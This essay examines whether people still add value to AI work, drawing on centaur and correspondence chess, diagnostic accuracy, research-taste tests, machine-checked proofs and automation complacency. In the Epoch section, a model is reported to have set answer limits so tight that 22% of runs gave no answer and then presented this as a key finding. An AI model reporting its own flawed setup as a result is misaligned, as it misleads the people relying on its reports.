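With a gap of 1,355 points, the human's expected score against the engine is about 0.0004 per game, or four points in 10,000 games. The human and engine scales are only roughly comparable, so the exact figure means little. But a difference of 183 points between two people is small next to that gap, so it isn't surprising that the difference stopped mattering.

A player whose record in earlier centaur games was one standard deviation better was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Krakowski and colleagues attribute this to skill at choosing an engine, tuning its settings and building the databases it uses. They searched extensively for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments and found none, perhaps because players keep their settings secret. Past success could also reflect faster computers or more free time, so it is hard to say how much of the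 advantage comes from skill.

Silberzahn (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the lesson of centaur chess to business, warning firms that their next competitor would be "a human who works better with a machine than you do". That may be good advice for beating other centaurs, but by then centaurs were struggling against engines. In the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, the engine Zor came first and the best centaur came third.

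Kasparov said that year that he was still confident a centaur with the right operator could beat the top machines. Cowen had already found it hard in 2013 to see any major advantage of centaurs over engines alone. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a person checking an engine had been able to beat any engine for 15 or 20 years, "and then it's just the machine". Counting from Deep Blue's victory, that period would have ended between 2012 and 2017, which fits Cowen's doubts and the 2017 result. However, one tournament is weak evidence, and freestyle players had little time to think.

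### The record of correspondence chess

Correspondence players have far more time, typically 50 days for every ten moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and nobody can compete at the top without them. If people can add something to an engine's play that takes patience, it should be visible in correspondence chess.

We can count the decisive games, those that somebody won, from the federation's tables. The counts below come from ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, reprints the table for the 32nd final, which he won. The figures for the last two finals come from reports by the federation's title tournament commissioner, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025, for the 33rd; Tani, 2026,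 for the 34th).

| World final | Began | Games finished | Decisive games | Winner's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | 2003 | 105 | 34 (32%) | 8 |
| 24th | 2009 | 136 | 35 (26%), three by default | 6 |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 (10%) | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 17 (13%), 13 of them one player's losses | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 10 (7%), all because a player died | 1 |
| 34th | 2024 | about 57 of 105 | 0 | undecided |

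For comparison, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s, before useful engines existed, with 12 more wins than losses.

One player lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd final, which inflates the number of decisive games. Edwards gives no reason for the losses, but it seems unlikely that 13 opponents simply outplayed him. Only four of the 120 games among the other 16 players were decisive.

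In the 33rd final, players drew all 126 games that they played out. The only wins came because Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the 29th final, died suddenly. Ten opponents got a win against him, drew all their other games and shared the title. The other six drew every game, including the one against Dronov, and finished half a point behind, so the timing of his death decided the world championship. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and all of them were draws.

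These players have complete authority. They can play any legal move, ignore the engine or resign a winning position, so their causal influence over the result is still large. But nearly all of that influence is the power to make things worse. One of Edwards's two wins in the 32nd final came from a clerical error, as he mentions in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). A person made that error, and no engine would have.

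### Where Edwards could see further than the engines

Edwards thinks people kept an advantage longest in positions where the pawns are locked together and a good plan takes dozens of moves. Engines calculate short sequences very well, but in such positions they may rate a dozen moves as equal, which doesn't help a player choose between them.

Edwards's most striking example is a game that began in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight. Engines rated it a mistake, even after days of calculation. But Edwards had written a long book about a particular bishop sacrifice, and he saw that if Black trapped the knight, he could make that sacrifice on move 16 and win by force. When he played the moves forward to that point and restarted the engine, it rated White as winning.

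Edwards suspects that engines drop a line of play early if it looks lost, so they never reach the sacrifice. Lobanov had often played this opening, but he discovered the problem only after move 14, when it was too late. About a month after the game ended, former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a different move.

Another example is Edwards's game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas. The engines of the time rated castling best on move 21. That would have led to an endgame with an extra pawn for White, but Black could have blocked the dark squares and made the pawn useless. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he won on move 77. The engines couldn't calculate that far ahead, but Edwards didn't need to because he knew which kinds of endgame tend to be winnable.

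In both games the person proposed something and the engine tested it. This is synergy, meaning that a team does better than its better member would alone, and it depended on specific chess knowledge. Krakowski and colleagues found that chess ratings hardly mattered in centaur games, which seems to conflict with this. But their players mostly had much less time per game, and a rating measures how well someone plays at the board, not whether they know one sacrifice better than anyone else. Edwards says the best correspondence players are strong at chess and able to run powerful computers.

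His third example is less convincing. In the 32nd final he played 119 moves against Sergey Osipov, using at least five days of computer time on each move. He planned to force one of Black's pawns down the board in stages and then break through on the other side. The engine listed more than ten equally rated moves at a time and never produced the plan.

Black's pawn took the second step on move 71. Edwards believed he could force the third, but not within 50 moves, and the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried another route and drew. He may well have understood the position better than his engine, but the engine rated his moves as no better than several others, and the draw gives no reason to think that rating was wrong.

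Edwards chose these games to make a case for correspondence chess, so they show the best a person could do, not what usually happened. In the magazine article he insists that there is "still a role for humanity", but his paper is gloomier. He dates the change to roughly 2021 to 2023, when engines built on neural networks took over. These learn to judge positions from huge numbers of games, while older engines relied more on brute calculation. When Edwards checked his old games with the new engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He writes that the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring in locked positions, as in the game against Osipov that he failed to win.

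The date is later than Amodei's, as one would expect if a person with five days per move can find things that a person with a few minutes can't. Much of what Edwards added was a method of taking a move that the engine had rejected, playing it forward and making the engine analyze it again. A programmer can build that into the next engine. A better process may therefore be a temporary advantage, since the person who discovers it also shows developers what to automate.

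### Draws and the ceiling of chess

The draws don't prove that people now add nothing. Chess is very probably a game in which neither side can force a win from the starting position, so two perfect players would always draw. Once both sides play almost perfectly, the better player has no way to show it. Every entrant in a correspondence final is also a centaur, so if they all improved on their engines' play by the same amount, they could draw as often as if none of them did.

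A ceiling also limits how much there is to add. Suppose that an engine playing alone would lose a fraction q of its games through avoidable mistakes, and that its human partner prevents a fraction r of those losses. Turning a loss into a draw is worth half a point, so:

added value per game = q × r / 2

If a chess engine would lose 20 of 100 games, a human partner who turns half of those losses into draws adds five points. If the engine would lose only one, an equally skilled partner adds a quarter of a point on average, because there is almost nothing left to correct.

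Which explanation is right matters a lot for predicting what will happen in other work, though it matters little for winning at chess. If people stopped helping because engines reached the best possible result, they might still help in fields where results can keep improving, such as medicine or engineering. If they stopped because they could no longer tell when the engine was wrong, the same thing could happen in any job where the machine gets far enough ahead.

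Edwards gives one reason to doubt that everyone had reached the ceiling. He says Russian players finished near the bottom of the team Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept them from getting powerful computers. If weaker machines still lose, machines can still make mistakes that a person might catch. But three of the ten players who shared the 33rd world title were Russian, and none of them lost a game. Either the shortage of computers was less serious than Edwards thought, or the three had found a way around it.

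### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein's computer simulation avoids the ceiling because its players make plenty of mistakes. It pairs two neural networks, Maia and Leela. Maia learned from human games, plays roughly like a strong amateur, and picks the same move as a human player more than half the time. Leela learned only by playing against itself, and players describe its style as alien. Neither network looks ahead through possible continuations.

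The pair plays against a third program, the engine Stockfish. The team plays any move Maia and Leela agree on, and a "manager" picks between their moves when they disagree. The human in a centaur team both forms an opinion about the position and decides when to trust it over the engine's. Separating these jobs lets Shoresh and Loewenstein test the second on its own.

They compared three kinds of manager. The first is a strong chess engine that rates both moves and picks the better one. The second is a network they trained on the results of the same team's earlier games. Its input includes the position but not the two moves, so it has to learn which partner tends to do better in which kind of position. The third is an "oracle", which plays out the rest of the game after each move, using the opponent's actual program, and picks the move that leads to the better result. Nobody could use an oracle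 in a real game, but it gives an idea of how much better the team could do.

Each version of the team played 1,000 games from 500 opening positions. Its score is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games. In the first experiment, the two networks were almost equally strong.

| Who played or chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Both, with a strong engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
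| Both, with the trained manager | 0.54 |
| Both, with the oracle | 0.80 |

The trained manager gained about 14 points per 100 games over Maia alone, a little over a third of the oracle's gain. It did better than the expert manager, even though the expert would have scored 0.94 alone at its strongest setting. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the expert choosing moves as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It may start a brilliant attack that its weaker teammates can't finish. For this job, information about the partners was more useful than greater chess skill, which is close to Kasparov's point about process.

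Some knowledge of chess seems to help. Although nobody had taught the trained manager the rules, it learned to attend more to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore doubt that a person who knew no chess could do the job. They also looked for simple rules a person could use to decide when to trust which partner, based on features such as the number of pieces left or the king's freedom to move. No single feature explained much, and a simple weighted sum of them produced no gain. A complicated combination helped, but a person would have trouble applying it.

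The second set of experiments is closer to a person working beside a much better machine. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three stronger versions, each against an opponent of about its own strength. With the weakest of these, the trained manager still produced a small gain and the expert a larger one. With the other two, neither manager did better than Leela alone. The oracle still produced considerable gains, but it rarely chose Maia's move.

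On this evidence, a much weaker partner can still contribute something valuable, but only in a few decisions, and nobody can tell which ones. Leela was scoring only about 50%, well below the ceiling of chess, so the team had plenty of room to improve. These results give some independent support to the second explanation, that people can no longer tell when the machine is wrong.

Two features of the simulation call for caution. First, the oracle knows exactly how its opponent will reply, so it can exploit almost any second opinion. Someone could test whether Maia's human style matters by replacing Maia with an equally weak network that had never seen a human game. If the oracle gained just as much, the gains would have little to do with people. Second, the manager can only pick one of two finished moves, whereas Edwards moved the pieces forward and went back to the engine with better questions.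 The simulation may therefore underestimate a patient human partner.

### An experiment with real players

Edwards scoffs at people who claim they could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop. "Were it so simple, let them prove it", he writes. Their attempts would be a good start, but organisers could run a proper experiment by entering unattended engines alongside centaurs in a correspondence tournament. Every entrant would need the same software, computers and time, and nobody should know which opponents were centaurs.

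Games would start from positions that give one side a clear advantage but not a certain win, so that fewer end in draws. Each centaur would play every position twice against the engine, once from each side. If people add nothing, the centaurs would score about 50%. They would score more if people have useful skill that frequent draws had hidden, and less if people mostly interfere.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose that half the games are decisive and the wins are evenly divided. The score of a single game then has a standard deviation of about 0.35. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 55%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the organisers would need:

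(2.8 × 0.35 / 0.05)² ≈ 400 games

That is about three world finals' worth. A third group of players could set up the engine but not change its moves. If they did as well as the full centaurs, the humans would be contributing through their preparation, as Krakowski and colleagues suggest. If only the full centaurs beat the unattended engines, the humans would be contributing through their judgment during the game, as Edwards believes.

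Like this experiment, the 2017 Ultimate Challenge let engines and centaurs compete, but it was a single tournament held before neural engines arrived. Researchers haven't given the question much attention since. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted recent research on chess into 84 groups of studies and found relatively little on collaboration between people and AI. They also warn that better human play with a machine's help does not establish synergy. A beginner who copies an engine's moves will play far better than before while adding nothing to the engine's play.

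### A game with a fixed goal

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not test whether people can contribute by deciding what the machine should aim for, because the rules of chess already define winning. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person working with a much better machine keeps a substantial share of the decision only when the two weigh the possible errors very differently, which rarely happens in chess.

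There are small exceptions. Before the 32nd final, Edwards estimated that winning one or two more games than he lost would be enough for the title. He also studied his opponents' past games and chose an opening that Osipov had once handled inaccurately. An engine that looks only for the best move against perfect play uses neither fact. Edwards was deciding how much risk to take and against whom, and this might have stayed useful even if the engine had found every good move by itself.

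Most important decisions outside chess depend more on choosing the goal. When an AI plans a city's transport, someone still has to decide how to weigh shorter journeys against demolished homes, and making the AI a better planner doesn't settle that. The decline of the centaur is therefore good evidence about people who help a machine reach an agreed goal, but weak evidence about people who choose the goal. But chess also makes it unusually easy to notice when a person has stopped helping, because every game ends in a score, whereas a transport planner might not find out for years.

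People still play correspondence chess. Entries to the preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although the commissioner had trouble finding 17 qualified players for the 34th final and started it with 15. Taking part can be worthwhile for its own sake, as Fourati and colleagues argue, and correspondence players lose little by playing for that reason, since nobody else's welfare depends on the result.

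## Whether people improve on AI in medicine, research and other work

Outside chess, a person who adds nothing to an AI's work can do harm. When a diagnostic AI is more accurate than the doctor using it, the doctor will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one and hurt the patient.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards for judging what the person contributes. Augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy requires the pair to beat the AI alone as well. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly unaided, and 85% with the help of an AI that would get 90% by itself. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI alone would have diagnosed more patients correctly. Augmentation may be enough for a hospital choosing a tool for its staff, but the doctor adds to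 the accuracy of the diagnosis only if there is synergy.

### When it pays to overrule a better machine

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

AI right, person wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

person right, AI wrong: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The person and the AI disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the person is right on four of those, or about 17%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, only the AI is right on 19.8 questions in 100 and only the person is right on 0.8, so the person is right in about 4% of disagreements.

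A person who always gives way to the first AI scores 95%, and one who always insists scores 80%. To do better than the AI, the person has to insist selectively. Let c be the fraction of the four winnable disagreements in which they insist, and f the fraction of the 19 losing ones. The pair then beats the AI by:

0.04c − 0.19f

The person improves on the AI only if they are at least 4.75 times as likely to insist on their answer when they are right as when they are wrong. That seems achievable for an expert who knows which cases they are good at. With the AI that is 99% accurate, the ratio has to be about 25, and even a person who always knew when they were right would add only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

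A person can sometimes have good reason to act on a 17% chance of being right. If the AI calls a patient healthy and the doctor suspects cancer, a 17% chance that the doctor is right is more than enough to justify another scan, because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. But the justification comes from that difference in harm, and an AI that accounted for it could order the scan itself.

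### What the person knows and the AI doesn't

The calculation treats the person as a less accurate copy of the machine. A real doctor may have noticed something that the AI never had access to, such as how a patient walked into the room. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a way to put a value on such knowledge. They define the value of any piece of information as the most it could reduce the expected cost of mistakes, if someone used it perfectly. The marginal value of the AI is what it adds to what the person already knows:

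v(AI | person) = v(both) − v(person)

Amin and colleagues use this to judge AI as an assistant. Turned round, the same formula gives the marginal value of the person:

v(person | AI) = v(both) − v(AI)

That difference is the most a person could add to the quality of a decision. It can be small for an expert and large for an amateur, because it depends on how much of their information the machine lacks.

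In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it and they drew on different evidence, the chance is 83.1%. The two flags together can justify a risky treatment that neither could justify alone. The doctor contributes here by agreeing with the AI, and the calculation about disagreements leaves that contribution out.

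The result depends on the two sets of evidence being different. If the doctor and the AI both read the same X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and people tend to miss this. Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent of what one already knows, and so counting the shared evidence twice. A doctor makes this mistake if she is worried by a blood test and becomes more worried because an AI that read the same test also flags a problem.

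Their model measures overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The table applies their formulas to a person who neglects correlation, assuming that general background knowledge about such cases is worth as much as the person's own information. It gives the AI's information as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | The AI's advice starts to help the person at | The AI alone becomes the best choice above |
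|---|---|---|
| 5% | any level | 10.8 times |
| 25% | any level | 2.6 times |
| 67% | 0.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 85% | never | 1.0 times |

When the overlap between the person and the AI is high, whichever has more knowledge should decide alone. When it is low, the person stays useful until the AI is far ahead.

Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will eventually do better than a person and the AI together if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This happens because people double count evidence the AI has already used. A perfectly rational person in the model never makes the decision worse, and improves it as long as they know something the AI doesn't. This is encouraging because training or a better display might reduce the double counting. An AI that told the doctor "I have already used the blood test" would prevent some of it.

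But the model also implies that the person's advantage will narrow. It divides the evidence into what the AI can access, such as records and test results, and what it can't, such as some observations made in person. As the AI improves, it collects more of the accessible evidence, until a person can add only the evidence it can't access. Amin and colleagues note that new sensors can give the AI access to more evidence. A camera in the consulting room, for example, would let it see how the patient walks.

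### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average across 370 comparisons, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation (augmentation), but they scored 0.23 of a standard deviation below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so there was no synergy.

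The average hides a very wide spread, and the best guide to it is who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
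|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. The calculation about disagreements is consistent with this. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, a person who disagreed with the AI about a hotel review would have been right only about 31% of the time, and someone who judges reviews barely better than chance would have little idea when those times were. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

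People add the most to AI's work on tasks they already do better than AI, and there are fewer such tasks every year, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will stay useful.

The kind of task also mattered. The pair fell short of its better member by 0.27 when people chose from fixed options, but beat it by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work divides naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the machine filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the entire job and the person then picked an answer. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the job in advance, and their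 average was positive, but that is too few to establish much.

The experiments stop in mid-2023, so nearly all of them used much weaker AI than people have now. If the pattern holds, stronger AI has moved more tasks from the first group into the second. Laboratory tasks also tend to give the person and the machine the same material, and Amin and colleagues would expect the person to add least in that case. An experiment about hotel reviews, for example, doesn't test what a nurse might add from having known a patient for ten years.

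Later work has not overturned the baseline. As evidence of augmentation, Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI advice improved the work of staff at large call centres. They also cite a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg from the same year, which shows that, except under restrictive conditions, nobody can guarantee that a combined prediction will beat both of its sources without data on how their answers are related. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 95%, for example, someone still has to find out which cases each of them gets wrong. The 2026 experiment with mixed groups, in which human contributions improved AI agents' creative work, fits the positive figure for creation tasks.

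### Doctors deciding and doctors voting

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), which Amin and colleagues discuss, giving radiologists an AI's predictions made their diagnoses worse in some circumstances. The predictions contained useful information, but the radiologists combined it badly with their own. This happened even though radiology seems a natural place for synergy, since radiologists have years of training and the AI has seen far more images.

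Groups that combine people and AI systems have done better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were significantly more accurate than groups of only people or only machines, because people and machines made systematically different errors. Adding a single AI to a group of people helped, as did adding people to a group of AIs.

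With pooling, no individual has to decide when to trust the machine, which is where the radiologists went wrong. Pooling can also make use of people who are individually much worse than the AI. For example, if the 95% AI is pooled with three doctors who are each right 80% of the time, and all four make independent errors, the group follows the AI unless all three doctors disagree with it.

All three doctors will correctly contradict the AI in 0.05 × 0.8³, or about 2.6%, of cases, and wrongly contradict it in 0.95 × 0.2³, or about 0.8%. So when all three disagree with the AI, they are right 77% of the time. Letting them overrule it in those cases raises the group's accuracy from 95% to 96.8%, even though each doctor alone should defer to the AI.

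If the AI were right 99% of the time, it would take four unanimous doctors to justify overruling it, and they would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to accuracy. The bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes doctors make mistakes independently. They attend similar medical schools, and the same misleading symptom can fool all of them. Written cases also favour the AI, since somebody has already examined the patient and written down the relevant findings.

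Voting also changes the kind of influence doctors have. A doctor's knowledge improves the diagnosis, but the rule for combining votes determines the result, so a doctor in a group of four who is sure the others are wrong can't overrule them.

### Research with a score and research without one

Diagnoses have right answers, at least eventually. Much research doesn't, and two tests from late 2026 seem to give opposite results about it.

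In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of what researchers call taste, the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Each participant received a fixed problem in AI research, proposed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A separate AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. There were eight problems, and participants had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

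Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months.

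The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test included no hybrids. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might have outperformed the model alone or slowed it down. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the best experts began by repeating an identical training run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models, rarely repeated an experiment. A human colleague who insisted on this check might well have improved its work, but a developer could put the same advice into the model's instructions, just as they could automate Edwards's habit of playing out a rejected chess move.

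Neither the experts nor the models submitted anything with a major component that was new to the literature, according to an AI that labelled the experts' submissions and 540 of the models' final ones. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a method in some important way. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for real invention, but this test offers little reassurance to people who expect to contribute the original ideas.

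The other test looks much better for people. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short reports and research planning. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models in October, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

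The models did worst on tasks that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still drew a cluttered chart, while a staff designer drew a simple one. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested newer models in November and none met the standard.

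A difference in feedback could explain why the two tests' results seem to conflict. In TasteVal, every participant could find out within minutes how good a solution was, while in Epoch's test a model had to work out for itself what a good report or chart would be. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran four of their problems without telling the models how the results would be scored, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, but a drop is what one would expect if the models rely heavily on a clear score.

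That suggests that deciding what counts as good work is a more durable job for people than picking experiments. Somebody wrote TasteVal's scoring rules, a few lines of code that determined what every model spent its 40 hours pursuing. Epoch's staff notice when a chart falls short of a standard they have never fully written down. Even at Epoch, though, AI is taking over the work one piece at a time. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate it.

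### Whether people have better taste

Other recent tests measure more directly whether AI can tell which research is worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were fairly good at finding the directions people took, but much worse at turning a direction into the specific approach people chose. Using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap.

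However, matching what people did is a questionable measure of taste, because an agent would lose marks for proposing a brilliant experiment that every human had overlooked. The result shows that AI agents would take research in a different direction, which matters to anyone who wants to keep influence over where it goes, but it doesn't show that the human choices were better.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoids that problem by running the experiments. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, then proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, and a separate program attempted all of them. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The experiments the models ranked highest were not clearly better than the ones they had written down first.

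This looks like an opening for a human partner, who could pick the best few from a long list. But that depends on people picking well, and they often disagree. Anthropic built a test from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of research proposals. Although it looked for cases on which researchers agreed, it estimates that another researcher would side with the recorded preference only 77% of the time. Where experts differ this much, some of what a person adds is skill and some is their own view of what matters. A better machine could replace the skill, but it has no obvious way to be more correct about what matters.

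### A proof that nobody could read

Mathematics is the opposite case, because a computer can check the result completely. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 300 words a page and a normal reading speed, one person would need over 650 eight-hour days to read it, and mathematics takes longer to read than most text. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, accepted the proof within hours.

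So people supplied the question, and a machine did the checking that referees would once have done. Alpöge's own influence is harder to judge. It depends on whether Claude would have found a proof from the problem statement alone, and we can't tell that from the finished proof.

Another proof from the same month shows the human part more clearly. An OpenAI system solved the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of the theory of particle forces. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI then examined the version written for Lean and affirmed it. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions describe the theory physicists had in mind, so a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass. To check the definitions, the physicists had to know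 what the question meant, which takes a great deal of expertise, but they had far fewer lines to read than the proof contains.

### Which contributions last longest

Of the things people contribute, second opinions on questions with definite answers are likely to lose their value first. If an AI is 95% accurate, an expert who is right 80% of the time could correct about four of its errors per 100 cases. If the AI is 99% accurate, the expert could correct fewer than one on average. Groups can remain useful somewhat longer than individuals, provided their members don't all make the same mistakes.

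The advantage people get from knowing things the machine doesn't can last much longer, however accurate the machine is, but they can easily lose it by sharing what they know. Once a doctor types "unsteady on her feet" into the record, the AI has that information too. The doctor still contributes by noticing such things, but more by supplying evidence than by weighing it.

Human judgment of open-ended work is still valuable, as the charts at Epoch show. How long it stays valuable depends on why the person's judgment is better. If the designer knows a general rule about clear charts, a model can learn it. But if the chart has to suit what Epoch wants to tell its readers, somebody has to express Epoch's preferences, because they are part of what makes the chart good.

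Improvement in AI is least likely to replace people in deciding what the work should achieve. A patient with advanced cancer may prefer a few more months of life or fewer weeks in hospital. Medical data alone cannot determine the right treatment, because it depends on what the patient wants. But an AI could ask the patient as well as a doctor could, and perhaps more patiently. In that case the lasting human contribution would come from the patient, who may know no medicine.

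## Whether people keep checking a machine that is usually right

People can correct an AI only if they still look at what it does. The calculations of when a doctor should overrule a machine assume that the doctor studies every case, and Edwards spent days on single chess moves. Someone supervising a machine that is nearly always right has much less reason to look. Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits decades before AI assistants existed.

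### Why people miss rare errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator watches for trouble. The designers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

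The obvious fixes for poor monitoring mostly shift the problem elsewhere. An alarm can catch what the operator misses, but someone must notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but operators can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller also masks a developing fault by compensating for the drift until the fault is too large to control.

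The operator then has to take over in an emergency, with no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for this. The operator is also out of practice. A skilled operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own adjustments.

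This loss of skill from leaving work to a machine is called deskilling. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Many of the programmers who now review an AI agent's code similarly learned to program by writing code themselves.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Automation complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

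Automation bias is a different failure, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence they have or could get. Suppose an AI prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. A complacent nurse doesn't open the patient's record and never learns of the allergy, while a biased nurse reads about the allergy and gives the drug anyway. Forcing nurses to open every record would therefore solve only part of the problem. The two failures overlap, because people can look at evidence without taking it in, and Parasuraman and Manzey give attention a central role in both. They found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

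### What it costs to catch an error

People who stop checking may simply have noticed that it rarely pays. Take an AI that makes one error in 1,000 items, and a person who needs two minutes to check an item and catches half of the errors:

time per error caught = time per check / (error rate × fraction caught)

2 minutes / (0.001 × 0.5) = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours

If the person's time costs $60 an hour, each caught error costs $4,000. That is worth paying to catch a fatal drug dose, but not a misspelling in an internal memo. If the next version of the AI makes one error in 10,000 items, each caught error will take 667 hours and cost $40,000, even though the person checks just as carefully as before.

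In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) distinguishes checking less from deskilling. As an AI becomes more reliable, the immediate benefit of checking falls, so people may check less while remaining fully able to do it. People who have lost the skill need practice or retraining, but people who have lost only the motive may just need a better reward or clearer responsibility. The two problems can also worsen each other, since someone who never checks may eventually forget how.

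Letting checks lapse can therefore be a reasonable choice, but people are badly placed to make it well. They learn how reliable a machine is from the errors they notice. If an AI errs in 1% of items and its reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, the reviewer sees one error per 1,000 items and may conclude that the AI errs only 0.1% of the time. Checking even less then seems sensible, and a reviewer who does so notices even fewer errors. The reviewer also saves two minutes by skipping a check, while an error would usually hurt someone else.

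Checking only where errors are likely would take much less time. If all the errors fell within a recognisable 1% of items, a reviewer could check ten items per 1,000 and would spend 40 minutes per error caught. Heydari cites the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening as a real example of selective checking. An AI helped to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination, which gave it some influence over how they spent their time. It also helped them to detect cancers. Compared with having two radiologists read every examination, this cut the reading workload by 44.3%, with a similar cancer detection rate.

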